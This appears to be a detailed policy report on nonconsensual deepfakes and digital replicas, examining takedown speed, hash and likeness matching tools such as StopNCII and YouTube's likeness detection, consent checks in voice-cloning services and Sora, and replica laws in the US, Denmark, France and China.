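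In this model, removal prevented at least 95% of the exposure when illegal posts lasted less than nine hours on average, but only about 60% when they lasted a day. Beyond about 46 days, it made almost no difference to how much illegal material was circulating. Removal after 48 hours is therefore late, even for a victim who complains as soon as a fake goes up.

The model assumes that illegal posts are as appealing as any others and spread only through followers' feeds. Neither assumption fits a fake nude of a classmate, which can do most of its damage in a group chat in one evening. Removing it from a public site would not undo that damage.

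Late removal can still help victims. *Hey Platforms*, a May 2026 Techdirt article, describes their fear that anyone who searches for their name, including employers and new partners, will find the pictures. Removing a two-year-old picture may matter a great deal to them, even if nobody has reshared it for months.

### What the platforms' own numbers leave out

The median of under 24 hours comes from the platforms' own transparency reports. These reports measure the time from notice to action, the part of the process that makes the platforms look best, and typically omit how long the material had been up before the notice.

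The European database has the opposite gap, since it gives posting and removal dates but no date of notice. It also lacks views and shares, so it doesn't show how many people saw a post before it was removed. Because it records only decisions to act, it can't show how many complaints a platform ignored, and it would omit cases like the 25 nudity reports that X never answered.

Replicas are especially hard to count because none of the categories that Truong and colleagues list for TikTok and YouTube is for synthetic media. The categories include fraud, defamation, privacy and, on TikTok, intimate images. A cloned voice in a scam advertisement might be counted under fraud or privacy, and a fake nude is counted with real ones, so nobody could use these figures to work out how many digital replicas the platforms removed.

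The Take It Down Act doesn't fill the gap, because it doesn't require platforms to publish anything about the requests they receive. Techdirt's article called on them to add the figures to their transparency reports voluntarily. The useful numbers would be how many requests arrived, how many the platform rejected and why, the median and slowest response times, and how often people had to report the same file again. The last figure would show whether the duty to remove identical copies works, since a platform could meet the 48-hour limit every time while a victim reports the same file every week.

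### After MrDeepfakes closed

Even a prompt removal may only move the material elsewhere. MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for fake porn, shut down on 5 May 2025, a week after the House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act. The site said a critical service provider had permanently ended its service. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025) examined whether the two events together reduced the sharing of fake porn on other sites.

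The study counted posts each week from 1 November 2024 to 30 September 2025 on three forums: 4chan's board for adult requests and two large porn sites, which it calls Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors.

A simple before-and-after count would mislead because a forum may be growing or shrinking anyway. So for each section likely to contain fakes, the researchers built a synthetic control, a mix of the same site's other porn sections weighted to closely track that section before the House vote. After the vote, the mix serves as an estimate of what would have happened without the law and the shutdown, and the gap between the section and the mix is the estimated effect.

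To test whether chance could produce such a gap, they repeated the calculation for each of the other sections as if it had been the one affected. The section that diverges most ranks first.

| Section | Posts per week compared with expected | Rank | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes and AI | +737 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, AI-generated | +103 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, fakes | +17 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
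| Website B, celebrities | −65 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |

Activity rose clearly in three sections and didn't change significantly in the other two. Website A also gained about 111 more new contributors a week than expected, and Website B's AI section gained 11 more. The 4chan result is the weakest of the three because the test had only ten sections to compare, so its p-value couldn't be lower than 0.1.

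The researchers also read the text of 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan board and judged that 86% asked someone to make a sexual fake. Most of the targets seemed to be private people, whom the posters described as girlfriends, wives, coworkers and classmates.

So the fakes didn't go away. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also say that the events caused the increases, which is harder to accept because posting on Website A began to climb in mid-March, six weeks before the House vote. They suggest that users may have anticipated the law, or that a British Online Safety Act deadline on 16 March may have contributed. 4chan was offline from 14 to 25 April, which makes the comparison there less reliable.

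Image generators were also getting better and easier to use during 2025. The comparison sections contain mostly ordinary porn, so they wouldn't show a boom in AI images that had nothing to do with Congress. Website B's "AI-generated" tag also covers both fakes of real people and pictures of invented ones.

Users moving over from MrDeepfakes can't easily account for the increase either. MrDeepfakes had collected 48,734 posts in about seven years, or roughly 130 a week. Website A alone gained more than five times that. Even if everyone on MrDeepfakes had moved there, they would not explain most of the increase unless MrDeepfakes had become far busier towards the end.

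The study also ends more than seven months before the Act required platforms to remove anything. During the study period, publishing a fake nude became a federal crime and one large site disappeared, but the forums had no new duty to act on complaints. The researchers found no sign of takedowns on any of them. The study is good evidence that the threat of prosecution didn't reduce posting on these forums in the first few months. It provides no evidence on whether the 48-hour duty has done better since.

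Earlier closures give some reason to doubt that shutting a site reduces total activity. MrDeepfakes opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfakes forum. In 2018, two large sex-advertising sites closed within two weeks of Congress passing laws against online sex trafficking. Research that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite found that advertising and visits grew on offshore sites within months. Other studies they cite found that bans reduced activity on the platform that imposed them. That can help a victim even if the total doesn't fall, because the people who know her are more likely to be on Instagram than on Website A.

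Complaints would meet different obstacles on each of the three forums. Website B seems to honour removal requests, and it keeps a list of more than 700 sites, models and publishers whose material it says it won't host. Website A offers no formal way to request removal, and its domain and hosting records point to Belize. 4chan explains how to file a Take It Down request, but its posts expire within days. By the time someone finds a fake of herself and files a request, the post may be gone, but anyone who saved the picture will still have it.

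## Can platforms find replicas without waiting for a complaint?

The European removal records suggest that an illegal post spends most of its time online before anybody reports it. A platform could shorten that wait by checking files as users upload them. File matching, which recognises copies of a picture or video that somebody has already identified, costs little to run, and platforms have used it for years, but it misses every new fake. Likeness matching, which searches for a particular person's face or voice, can find new fakes if that person has handed over biometric data, but it sometimes matches the wrong person.

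### Copies of a known file

A file-matching system stores a digital fingerprint, or hash, of each known file and computes a hash for every upload. If an upload's hash matches a stored one, the platform has found a copy.

An exact hash is cryptographic, so any change to the file produces a very different hash. Under SHA-256, a common standard, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. False matches are practically impossible, so a platform can safely delete exact matches without a human check. But a cropped copy of a picture won't match the original, and neither will a copy that a phone has compressed automatically.

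A perceptual hash is a code that records roughly what a picture looks like, so small changes to the picture leave most of the code unchanged. A simple version shrinks the picture to a grid of, for example, nine grey squares, then writes 1 for each square brighter than the average and 0 for each darker one. Real systems use the same principle with far more squares and more complex mathematics.

| Picture | Brightness of the nine squares (0 is black, 255 is white) | Average | Code | Digits that differ |
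|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake that a victim has reported | 200 190 60 / 180 90 50 / 170 80 40 | 118 | 110 100 100 | |
| The same picture, brightened and compressed | 214 206 77 / 193 106 64 / 186 94 55 | 133 | 110 100 100 | 0 |
| The same picture, mirrored | 60 190 200 / 50 90 180 / 40 80 170 | 118 | 011 001 001 | 6 |
| A new fake of the same person | 70 180 190 / 60 170 50 / 160 150 40 | 119 | 011 010 110 | 5 |

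The platform decides how many digits can differ between two pictures' hashes for them to still count as a match. If it allows one, it catches the brightened copy but misses the mirrored one. If it allows six, it catches both but also wrongly matches about nine in ten unrelated pictures, because the hashes of unrelated pictures match on roughly half their digits by chance. A better fix for mirroring is to store the hash of the mirrored picture too.

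There's no such fix for the new fake. It shows the same woman, but a hash only records where a picture is light and dark, and the generator has drawn her in a new pose against a new background. The two pictures' hashes won't match, so the fingerprint duty in the NO FAKES bill wouldn't catch the new one.

Uploaders also alter files deliberately. YouTube lists mirroring, added frames, colour shifts, changed proportions and altered pitch among the ways people try to evade its copyright software. Even so, blocking copies works at a large scale. In the second half of 2023, YouTube blocked more than four million uploads that copied videos it had already removed after copyright complaints. A large platform could presumably do the same for reported nudes, though the Take It Down Act doesn't clearly require it.

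### Faces and voices

Likeness matching compares people rather than files. Software trained on many photographs converts a face into a list of numbers called a template. Photographs of the same person tend to produce similar templates, and photographs of different people tend to produce different ones. When someone uploads a video, the software computes a template for each face in it and measures the distance to the template of every enrolled person. It counts a short enough distance as a match. Voice matching does the same with recordings.

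A convincing replica has to resemble its subject, so it should be close to the subject's template even if the file is new. If the diet-pill seller from the earlier example kept generating new videos of the teacher, every one could match.

Face matching can confuse people who look alike because their templates are similar, a kind of error that file matching rarely makes. The number of false matches also grows with the number of comparisons. Suppose a system wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons, and users upload ten million faces a day. Each enrolled person would then find about ten strangers in their results every day. If a million people enrolled, each uploaded face would match one wrong person on average. The platform could demand closer matches, but it would then miss more fakes, particularly blurry ones. These rates are illustrative, and YouTube's help pages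 don't give the real ones.

A match also shows only who probably appears in the video. The platform still has to work out whether the footage is synthetic, since an ordinary interview clip matches just as well. Even if it establishes both, it won't know whether the person gave permission.

### Hash lists for intimate images

StopNCII.org is a free service for adults who fear that someone will share a nude of them, or who know that someone already has. The Revenge Porn Helpline, part of the British charity SWGfL, runs it. The service's home page, *Stop Non-Consensual Intimate Image Abuse*, explains who can use it and how.

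1. The user confirms that they are the person in the picture, that they are over 18 and were when it was taken, and that they still have the file. The picture must show them nude, semi-nude or in a sexual act.
2. They select the picture or video on their own phone or computer, which computes the hash there. The picture never leaves the device.
3. StopNCII sends the hash to participating companies.
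4. The companies use it to detect copies on their services and remove them.

The service accepts "semi-nude" pictures, so it is broader than the Take It Down Act and probably covers the lingerie fakes that the Act leaves out. It can also act before anything goes online, which no takedown law can do. But a woman who has only heard that a fake of her is going round a group chat can't hash it until somebody sends her a copy. And because the site promises matches only for duplicates, it would be safer for her to submit any cropped version separately.

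StopNCII.org held hashes for two million images by November 2025, 97% more than a year before, and had supported over 785,000 cases, according to the UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025). These figures count what people submitted, so they don't show how often a hash matched an upload or how many posts the service has stopped. StopNCII's home page also mentions 300,000 removed images and a removal rate above 90%, but those figures describe the helpline's own work since 2015.

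Participation is voluntary. When StopNCII passed a million hashes, about a year before it reached two million, SWGfL listed 12 existing partners, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Reddit, Snap, Microsoft Bing, Pornhub and OnlyFans, and announced that Bitly and Resolver were joining. Bluesky, F2F.com and SafetyKit followed in November 2025. Adult sites are well represented. *Integrating StopNCII.org Into Your Platform*, a guide from the Free Speech Coalition, the adult industry's trade association, recommends the service to any platform that takes uploads.

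The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit, runs a similar service for children called Take It Down. It's older than the Act of the same name and legally separate from it. Anyone can use it, without giving a name, for a nude or sexual picture of themselves from before they turned 18, even if they are now an adult. They pick the file on their own device, and the site computes the hash there. NCMEC then passes the hash to participating companies, which check their public or unencrypted services for matches.

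It is hard to establish how many of the pictures are replicas, and the same is true of the child exploitation reports that NCMEC receives separately. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops*, a first look at its 2025 data, counts more than 133,000 reports that pointed to generative AI but contained too little information to tell how it was used.

### YouTube's likeness detection

YouTube built its likeness-matching tool with CAA, a Hollywood talent agency. Applicants must be over 18 and own or manage a channel. They submit a government photo ID and a short selfie video, and the check can take up to five days. Without the ID, an impostor could enrol someone else's face and report that person's videos.

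The tool builds a template from the selfie video and from faces in the applicant's own uploads, then scans each new YouTube video once. It doesn't scan older videos (Rijo, 2026, *Likeness detection*), so it won't find a fake uploaded the day before the person enrolled.

To find enrolled faces, the software has to detect every other face too, including children's. YouTube discards the data on unenrolled faces immediately and says it can't identify those people. For people who enroll, it keeps the template, selfie video and legal name for up to three years after they last signed in, unless they turn the feature off. Enrolling doesn't give YouTube permission to train its generative models on the data.

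Possible matches go into a review queue, which the person can filter by number of views. They can then:

- ask YouTube to remove the video under its privacy rules
- file a copyright complaint, if the video reuses their own footage
- archive the match and leave the video up

YouTube's likeness detection tool does the searching that a private person can't, but this is still takedown on complaint, because YouTube doesn't act on a match until the person objects. Even then, it may not remove the video. Digital Watch's *YouTube expands AI likeness detection tool to more creators* lists the factors YouTube considers, which include whether the video is realistic, whether it carries an AI label and whether the person is uniquely identifiable, with exceptions for parody and satire. Some of the videos the tool flags are genuine footage, which the privacy rules don't cover.

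Since August 2026, a complaint to YouTube can also lead to a "likeness claim", which may block a video completely. *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* (Rijo, 2026) lists the four grounds on which an uploader can dispute a claim: the person consented, the video is parody, satire or in the public interest, nobody altered the footage, or the person isn't in it. An AI label is no defence. The claim doesn't put a strike on the uploader's channel, which is sensible because software can easily confuse two faces. YouTube has not said how long a dispute takes, whether a human always reviews it or how many disputes succeed.

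The new claims may also expose the person who complains. In May, according to PPC Land's *YouTube's AI face shield now covers every creator 18 and over*, YouTube did not give the complainant's name to the uploader. Under the August announcement, an uploader sees who filed the claim and whose likeness the system detected. Unlike an actor's agent, someone whose former partner made the fake might mind being named.

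The tool has grown quickly:

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | YouTube and CAA announced the project |
| April 2025 | YouTube named the first creators to test it, including MrBeast and Marques Brownlee |
| October 2025 | Access opened to the Partner Program, whose members earn money from their channels |
| March 2026 | A pilot began for officials, political candidates and journalists |
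| April 2026 | Talent agencies and the entertainers they represent got access |
| May 2026 | Access began opening to every creator aged 18 or over, though not in every country |
| August 2026 | Likeness claims could block videos |
| September 2026 | YouTube announced voice matching as an addition to face matching |
| December 2026 | Matching of singing voices began rolling out to artists who opt in |

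YouTube's September change to likeness detection was limited. *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections* (Macdonald, 2026) describes voice as an extra layer that should make matches more accurate, and *Made on YouTube 2026* (Stout) reports that it would arrive after a mobile version of the tool. A cloned speaking voice over stock footage may therefore still escape detection. The singing tool goes further, because it searches for AI-generated imitations of an artist's voice. *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* (Diab, 2026) announced it on 4 December. It is aimed at songs like "Heart on My Sleeve" and is too new to have results.

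YouTube doesn't appear to have published how many people have enrolled, how many matches they get or how many videos it removes. It also declined to tell Axios who was in the March pilot, including whether President Trump was (*YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists*, 2026).

The closest thing to a figure comes from Amjad Hanif, YouTube's vice president of creator products. In techyes' *Youtube is expanding its ai deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists*, Hanif says that creators see plenty of matches but that the volume of removal requests is "really, really low", because most of the videos are "fairly benign or additive". He may be right, since professional creators often welcome fan edits. But requests would also be low if genuine clips filled the queue, or if people found complaining tedious. And in March the tool mainly served people who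 earned a living on YouTube, whose requests are a poor guide to what a schoolteacher would want removed.

TikTok was testing its own likeness tool in July, according to *After YouTube, TikTok is testing its own AI likeness detection tool* (Priyadarshini, 2026). Meta has used facial recognition against scam advertisements that use celebrities' faces. Firms such as Loti and Vermillio sell monitoring services that search the public web for a client's face or voice and help get unauthorised copies taken down. These firms can search many sites at once, which YouTube's tool can't, but they can only find a fake after it is published, and they depend on the host to remove it.

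### What Content ID's record suggests

YouTube has matched uploads automatically for nearly 20 years, through a copyright system called Content ID. Record labels, film studios and other approved owners supply reference files, and the software compares uploads with them. When it finds a match, it claims the video for the owner, who can block it, track it or take the advertising money. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* gives the latest figures:

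| Stage | Claims in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Content ID claims | 2,502,941,368 |
| Claims that uploaders disputed | 12,840,608 (0.51%) |
| Disputes that ended in the uploader's favour | 67.42%, or about 8.7 million |
| Claims that reached the last stage, where the owner must sue or let the video stand | 10,698 |
| Claims that led to a lawsuit | fewer than 1% of those 10,698 |

The matching is probably accurate. Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert tested it by uploading several thousand videos in private mode, and in *Out of Tune?* they call the technology advanced and focus on the institutional arrangements around it. But the dispute rate of half a percent is weak evidence of accuracy, because owners chose to earn money from over 90% of the claims. Those videos stayed up, so many uploaders with a good objection had little reason to make it.

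Uploaders win two-thirds of disputes, typically because the owner releases the claim or lets the 30-day review period pass without answering. A win therefore doesn't necessarily mean that anyone decided the claim was wrong.

Some lessons from Content ID should carry over to faces and voices. It shows that a platform can check every upload at very large scale, let uploaders object and leave very few cases for the courts. It also shows an advantage of automatic detection over human searching, since uploaders disputed 0.42% of automatic claims and 0.97% of owners' manual claims in the second half of 2023.

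When Content ID matches a video, the video usually stays up and the owner gets paid. YouTube offers no revenue share on likeness claims, and most people in a fake wouldn't want one, so the video is either blocked or left alone. This gives uploaders much more reason to dispute a claim. If likeness claims became common, their dispute rate would probably be well above half a percent.

Likeness claims are also harder to decide than music claims. Whether a video contains a song is a factual question, although copyright law may still excuse the song's use. For a likeness claim, somebody has to judge whether the face is the claimant's, whether the footage is synthetic, whether the claimant consented and whether the video is satire. Software can help with the first two questions, but the uploader has to prove consent with paperwork.

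Content ID and likeness detection differ most in who can use them. Likeness detection is open to any adult with a channel, while only 7,626 rightsholders could use Content ID in 2025, and 4,454 did. YouTube cites abuse as a reason for caution about making tools more widely available, and there is some evidence for this. Its public copyright form, which 295,531 people and companies used that year, attracted attempted abuse at more than ten times the rate of its other removal tools. Likeness detection's ID check should keep out most impostors, but it does nothing to stop real people from trying to suppress fair parodies of themselves.

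### Whom matching misses

A likeness tool protects only people who enrol, and enrolling on YouTube requires a channel, a government ID and a face scan given to Google. People then have to enrol again on other platforms. StopNCII can pass one hash to every partner because a hash reveals little about the picture. But a shared list of face templates would be a biometric database of the people most worried about misuse of their faces, and nobody has an equivalent of StopNCII for faces at YouTube's scale.

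The fifteen-year-old has the least protection. She is too young for both YouTube's tool and StopNCII. If a classmate uploads a fake video of her saying something vile, the software will detect her face and then discard the data. NCMEC's service would accept a fake nude of her, but not that video.

Some small sites are missing because they can't afford the engineering. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that fights child sexual abuse imagery, offers small businesses a hash-matching tool, described in IWF's *Image Intercept*. Regulators can also compel sites to match files, and IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery* reports that Britain's regulator has extended that duty to more services, including pornography sites. Those measures concern images of children. Matching pictures of adults is usually voluntary, and sites that exist to host fake nudes won't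 do it. Website A, the forum with Belize hosting records and no formal way to request removal, is unlikely to volunteer.

When messages are end-to-end encrypted, the company carrying them can't see the images, so it can't hash them or compare faces. Any checking would have to happen on the phone before the message is sent. In 2021 Apple announced a similar system to detect child abuse images in photos being uploaded to its cloud storage. It dropped the plan in 2022 after privacy researchers objected that governments could demand that the same software search for other things.

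## How does asking permission first work?

Matching software can only look for fakes that already exist. Consent in advance should settle whether a copy is allowed before anyone makes it. The permission can be a clause in a contract, a recording that a likeness tool requires before cloning anyone, or an entry in a consent registry that many tools could check. Lawmakers have made the most progress on contracts, but contracts do the least to protect a fifteen-year-old whose classmate has found a nudify tool.

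### Consent on paper

Performers' contracts have long included clauses that let a producer use a recording in any medium, including ones nobody has invented yet. Once software could make an actor speak new lines, a producer could read such a clause as permission for a replica. California's AB 2602, in force since January 2025, makes a replica clause unenforceable if all of these are true:

- the replica would do work that the performer would otherwise have done in person
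- the contract doesn't describe the intended uses with reasonable specificity
- neither a lawyer nor a union negotiated the replica terms for the performer

A clause is void only if it meets all of the conditions, so a vague clause still binds an actor whose lawyer negotiated it, and a detailed clause binds an actor who had no lawyer.

New York has applied almost the same test since the same date. Its Fashion Workers Act, in force since June 2025, also requires models' written consent to the scope, purpose, pay and duration of any replica. Without that rule, a clothing company could photograph a model once and generate the rest of the catalogue.

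SAG-AFTRA had already won similar terms in the agreement that ended its 2023 strike against the film studios. Under that agreement, a studio needs an actor's consent for a replica, whether it scans the actor on the job or builds the replica from old footage. The studio pays for a scanned replica according to the days the actor would have worked. For a replica built from old footage, the studio and the actor negotiate a price, with no minimum.

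After a person dies, their heirs decide whether to allow a replica. Under California's AB 1836, anyone who puts a replica of a dead performer in a film or recording without the heirs' consent owes them at least $10,000, unless an exception such as satire or documentary applies. The protection lasts 70 years and covers only people whose voice or likeness had commercial value. New York's 2021 statute on dead performers exempted producers who put a conspicuous disclaimer in the credits, but a December 2025 law moved the state towards requiring the heirs' consent.

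The U.S. Senate's NO FAKES bill would set national rules for these licences. A licence from a living adult would have to be in writing, describe the intended uses with reasonable specificity and last no more than ten years. The original text let an authorised representative sign, but the committee's version requires the person's own signature. A licence from a minor would last at most five years, end when the minor turns 18 and need a court's approval. Nobody could sell the right outright while alive, and the committee added that creditors couldn't seize it in a bankruptcy.

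These limits are looser than they look. After a licence expires, the producer may keep using any replica already in a film or recording, as long as it follows the old terms, so the ten-year cap mainly restricts new replicas. The bill also exempts any licence under a union agreement that addresses replicas, even from the rules for minors, so a child actor covered by one would not need court approval. That is probably fine when the union is SAG-AFTRA, but the bill sets no minimum standard for the agreement's terms.

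Donaldson (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, notes that the bill would override later state laws on replicas but keep those in existence on 2 January 2025. The two California laws and New York's contract rule took effect on 1 January 2025. New York's December 2025 law came after the cutoff, so the bill may override it where it applies to films and songs.

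A contract binds only the people who sign it. It works when the maker of the replica is a company with employees and a union to answer to, but it doesn't stop a scammer from cloning a voice without permission.

### A check inside the tool

A likeness tool can ask for permission when someone uploads a voice sample or a photograph. The better voice services do it roughly like this:

1. The customer uploads a recording of the voice to clone.
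2. The service displays a statement of consent, ideally with some random words that the speaker can't have said in public before.
3. The speaker reads the statement into a microphone.
4. Software checks that the words are right and that the same person spoke in both recordings.

Avatar services, which animate a person from a short video, get consent on camera. In a simpler method, the customer ticks a box saying that the speaker agreed.

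In 2025 the American consumer group Consumer Reports tested six voice-cloning products and concluded in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* that four of the companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. The details below come from NBC Miami.

| Service | What it asked for | How the safeguard held up |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT, Lovo | A ticked box saying the speaker had agreed | Nothing tested whether this was true |
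| Resemble AI | A live recording instead of an uploaded file | The testers played a recording from a computer |
| Descript | A recorded statement of consent | Hard to fake, except with a clone from another service |

Descript's check assumes that nobody else can produce the right voice reading the right sentence, but the services in the top row sell exactly that ability. Anyone who beats the check this way already has a clone, and would only bother if Descript's were better. When companies adopt consent checks one at a time, a careful company can keep its own product from cloning people without permission, but a speaker's safety still depends on the most careless service on the market.

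Consumer Reports wants companies to add a technical check that the speaker has consented, and argues that products with minimal safeguards may already break consumer protection law. Nobody appears to have repeated the test, so some of these services may have improved since. Voice actors are also suing Lovo, saying it cloned their voices without permission.

### What happened with Sora

The best-known test of building consent into an AI tool was Sora, a phone app that OpenAI launched at the end of September 2025 for making and sharing short AI videos. Its main feature, "cameo", let users scan their faces and record their voices so that Sora could generate videos of them.

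According to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly*, only the user decided who else could use their cameo, and they could revoke that access at any time. The options ran from nobody else to everyone on the app. The boxer and influencer Jake Paul chose to let the public use his. According to a later page, *Creating with Sora safely*, OpenAI also gave people rights over videos that included them, even drafts that other users hadn't posted. This went well beyond takedown on complaint, because if a friend misused someone's cameo, that person could find the video before anyone else saw it.

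OpenAI said it blocked depictions of living public figures who hadn't enrolled. But the voice and likeness of *Breaking Bad* star Bryan Cranston appeared in Sora videos without his consent, and he reported this to SAG-AFTRA. OpenAI called the videos "unintentional generations", strengthened its guardrails and kept its opt-in policy, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens Sora 2 safeguards after Bryan Cranston's likeness appears without consent*.

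The cameo settings controlled whose scan a user could call up, but the video model had also learned about famous faces during training. A prompt describing a famous character could presumably still produce the likeness of the actor who played him. OpenAI therefore also needed a filter, which failed in Cranston's case.

MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025) reported that OpenAI also promised to respond "expeditiously" to complaints. The copyright takedown law uses the same word for how fast a host must act. Sora still needed a process for handling complaints, even with a consent rule.

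OpenAI initially had no consent rule for the dead. Michigan Public's *Hollywood pushes OpenAI for consent* (2025) described user-made videos of Fred Rogers, Tupac Shakur and Robin Williams. Users also made videos of Martin Luther King Jr., which OpenAI paused in mid-October after his daughter Bernice objected to how they portrayed him. OpenAI argued that there were free speech interests in depicting historical figures, but said that estates could ask it to exclude someone (Fortune, 2025). So the living had to opt in, while the families of the dead had to notice the videos and opt out. *Forgiveness Before Permission*, a University of Miami Law Review article, criticises OpenAI for leaving individuals and estates to search the internet for misuse. In November the advocacy group Public Citizen demanded that OpenAI withdraw the video model.

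The app's downloads peaked at about 3.3 million that month, according to iAfrica. OpenAI had to rename cameos "characters" after the company Cameo took it to court.

On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora, for reasons that seem to have had little to do with consent. Sora used a lot of scarce computing power, and OpenAI wanted to concentrate on fewer products (Axios, *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*, 2026). The company also dropped its plans for video generation in ChatGPT and wound down a $1 billion deal with Disney (Field, *Why OpenAI killed Sora*, 2026). *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* gives the closing dates as 26 April for the app and website and 24 September for the API, which let other companies' software use the model.

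Civil society groups complained that the closure left people without redress for harm that Sora videos had already caused. Closing the app also ended its controls, so a person who had let friends use their cameo can no longer see in Sora what those friends made. Any video that a friend downloaded still exists.

Sora shows that a popular tool can make ordinary users opt in. But OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how many people created cameos, how often they revoked access or how many unauthorised replicas got past its filters, so it's unclear how often the safeguards failed.

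### A registry that every tool could check

Sora's permissions applied only within Sora. Someone who wanted the same control over every likeness tool would need a shared consent registry. The design of that registry depends largely on how tools should treat people who aren't listed in it.

If the registry lists people who have said yes, a missing entry means no. The customer tells the tool whose replica they want, and the software compares the uploaded face only with that person's entry. If the registry instead lists people who have said no, the software has to compare the uploaded face with everyone on it, because a customer with a classmate's photograph won't volunteer that she is on the list.

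A list of refusals makes far more mistakes than a list of permissions. Suppose the tool makes one false match in a million comparisons, an illustrative error rate from YouTube-style matching, and the registry holds a million people. A list of permissions would wrongly match an impostor's upload about once in a million attempts. With a list of refusals, the tool compares each uploaded face with all million entries, and the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 63%. It would turn away most people who had never refused anything, unless it demanded closer matches and missed more of the real refusals.

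A list of refusals is also riskier to keep, because it would have to hold face templates. A thief could use a stolen template to recognise its owner in other footage, and the owner couldn't change their face as they could a leaked password. Illinois requires a company to get someone's written consent before collecting a scan of their face geometry, so a tool that scanned every upload to comply with one consent law could break another.

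A registry of permissions can hold much less. It could store a way to contact each person, send a request to their phone and pass the answer back to the tool. It would still need a reliable way to check that the phone belongs to the right person.

The existing schemes are private and mainly serve people who work in entertainment. The talent agency CAA stores scans of its clients' faces, bodies and voices in the CAA Vault, and the clients control who can use them. In 2024 SAG-AFTRA agreed terms with Narrativ, an online marketplace where members can offer replicas of their voices for audio advertisements and decide which advertisers to accept. YouTube stores enrolled people's faces so it can search for them, but its system doesn't give other companies' tools a record of who has given permission. There appears to be no general register of living people's choices that likeness tools must consult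 by law.

The NO FAKES bill would create a public register covering only people who have died. Heirs would control replicas for ten years after the death without registering. To keep the right longer, they would have to file a notice with the Copyright Office, show authorised public use of the person's voice or likeness in the previous two years, and renew every five years, up to 70 years after the death. The committee's version made renewal easy for famous people's heirs, because having an old film or recording on sale counts as use. The Copyright Office would publish the notices in an online directory with the heirs' contact details.

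Fred Rogers died in 2003, so under the committee's version his heirs would have 90 days after the law took effect to register. After that, a company that wanted to recreate him could search the directory to find out whom to ask, or whether nobody had claimed the right in time. For someone who died last year, an empty result wouldn't show that the right was unclaimed, because registration is voluntary in the first ten years after death.

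### Laws that start from consent

Denmark has attracted the most attention for proposing to give everyone a right over realistic digital imitations of themselves. The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced the bill on 8 October 2026. It still needs parliament's approval, and she hopes it will take effect around the new year, according to The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026). An earlier version was due to take effect on 1 July 2026.

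The *Draft act amending the Copyright Act* would bar anyone from making a realistic digital imitation of a person's appearance or voice available to the public without that person's consent. The protection would last until 50 years after the year of the person's death and cover foreigners as well as Danes. Performers would get a separate right against imitations of their performances.

The draft made an exception for satire, parody and criticism of people in power, unless the imitation was misinformation that could seriously endanger someone else's rights or essential interests. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) describes the same exception in the October bill. Somebody turned Stampe's profile picture into a video in which she appeared to speak, and she found it very intrusive even though it may have been labelled as satire. Her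 own bill might still allow that video. According to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026), she told the Danish news agency Ritzau that the courts would have to decide what was really satire and that drawing the line would be hard.

The Danish right does not cover making a replica and keeping it, and no tool would have to check for permission. The draft also left the new general right off the Copyright Act's list of offences, so breaching it would not bring a fine under that Act. Its main purpose was to make unauthorised replicas illegal content, so that platforms would have to handle complaints about them under the Digital Services Act. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes enforcement in the same way, and Stampe has said that a central aim is to get technology companies to remove fakes quickly. Danes would have much stronger grounds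 for complaint, but they would still have to complain themselves. Denmark already goes further on sexual fakes, because its Criminal Code punishes people who make them without justification as well as people who share them.

Some lawyers object to putting the right in copyright law. Melian Pérez and Herrerías Castro (2026), in *Copyright or personality rights?*, call the proposal fundamentally flawed in concept and purpose, though they accept that it is well intentioned. The choice of statute may matter less to a victim than whether a platform's staff, who already handle copyright complaints routinely, recognise the claim.

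France makes it a crime to publish an AI-generated representation of someone without their consent, unless the content is obviously artificial or labelled as such. The small AI label on the teacher's diet-pill video might therefore be a defence in France, though it wouldn't help the seller under the NO FAKES bill.

China comes closest to building a consent question into the tool. Its rules on "deep synthesis", China's legal term for generating or altering media with AI, took effect in January 2023. A service that lets people edit faces or voices must prompt users to tell the person whose face or voice it is and get that person's separate consent. The service doesn't have to see that consent, so in effect the rule makes a consent tick-box compulsory. Services must also verify users' identities, which should make it easier to trace anyone who ticks the box dishonestly.

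Separate provisions in China's Civil Code protect people against others making or publishing their portrait without consent, so Chinese law covers private creation more clearly than the Danish bill. The European Commission's IP Helpdesk, in *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026), nevertheless describes China's approach mainly as content governance and labelling. China's labelling rules have applied since September 2025.

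| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What needs permission | Who checks before generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 2602 and New York's contract rule | In force | A replica that does a performer's job | The company hiring the performer |
| AB 1836 | In force | A replica of a dead personality in a film or recording | The production company |
| NO FAKES bill | Stalled in the Senate | Publishing a replica | Nobody |
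| Danish bill | Awaiting parliament's approval | Publishing a realistic imitation | Nobody |
| French criminal law | In force | Publishing a fake that isn't obviously artificial or labelled | Nobody |
| China's deep-synthesis rules | In force | Editing someone's face or voice | The user, after a prompt |

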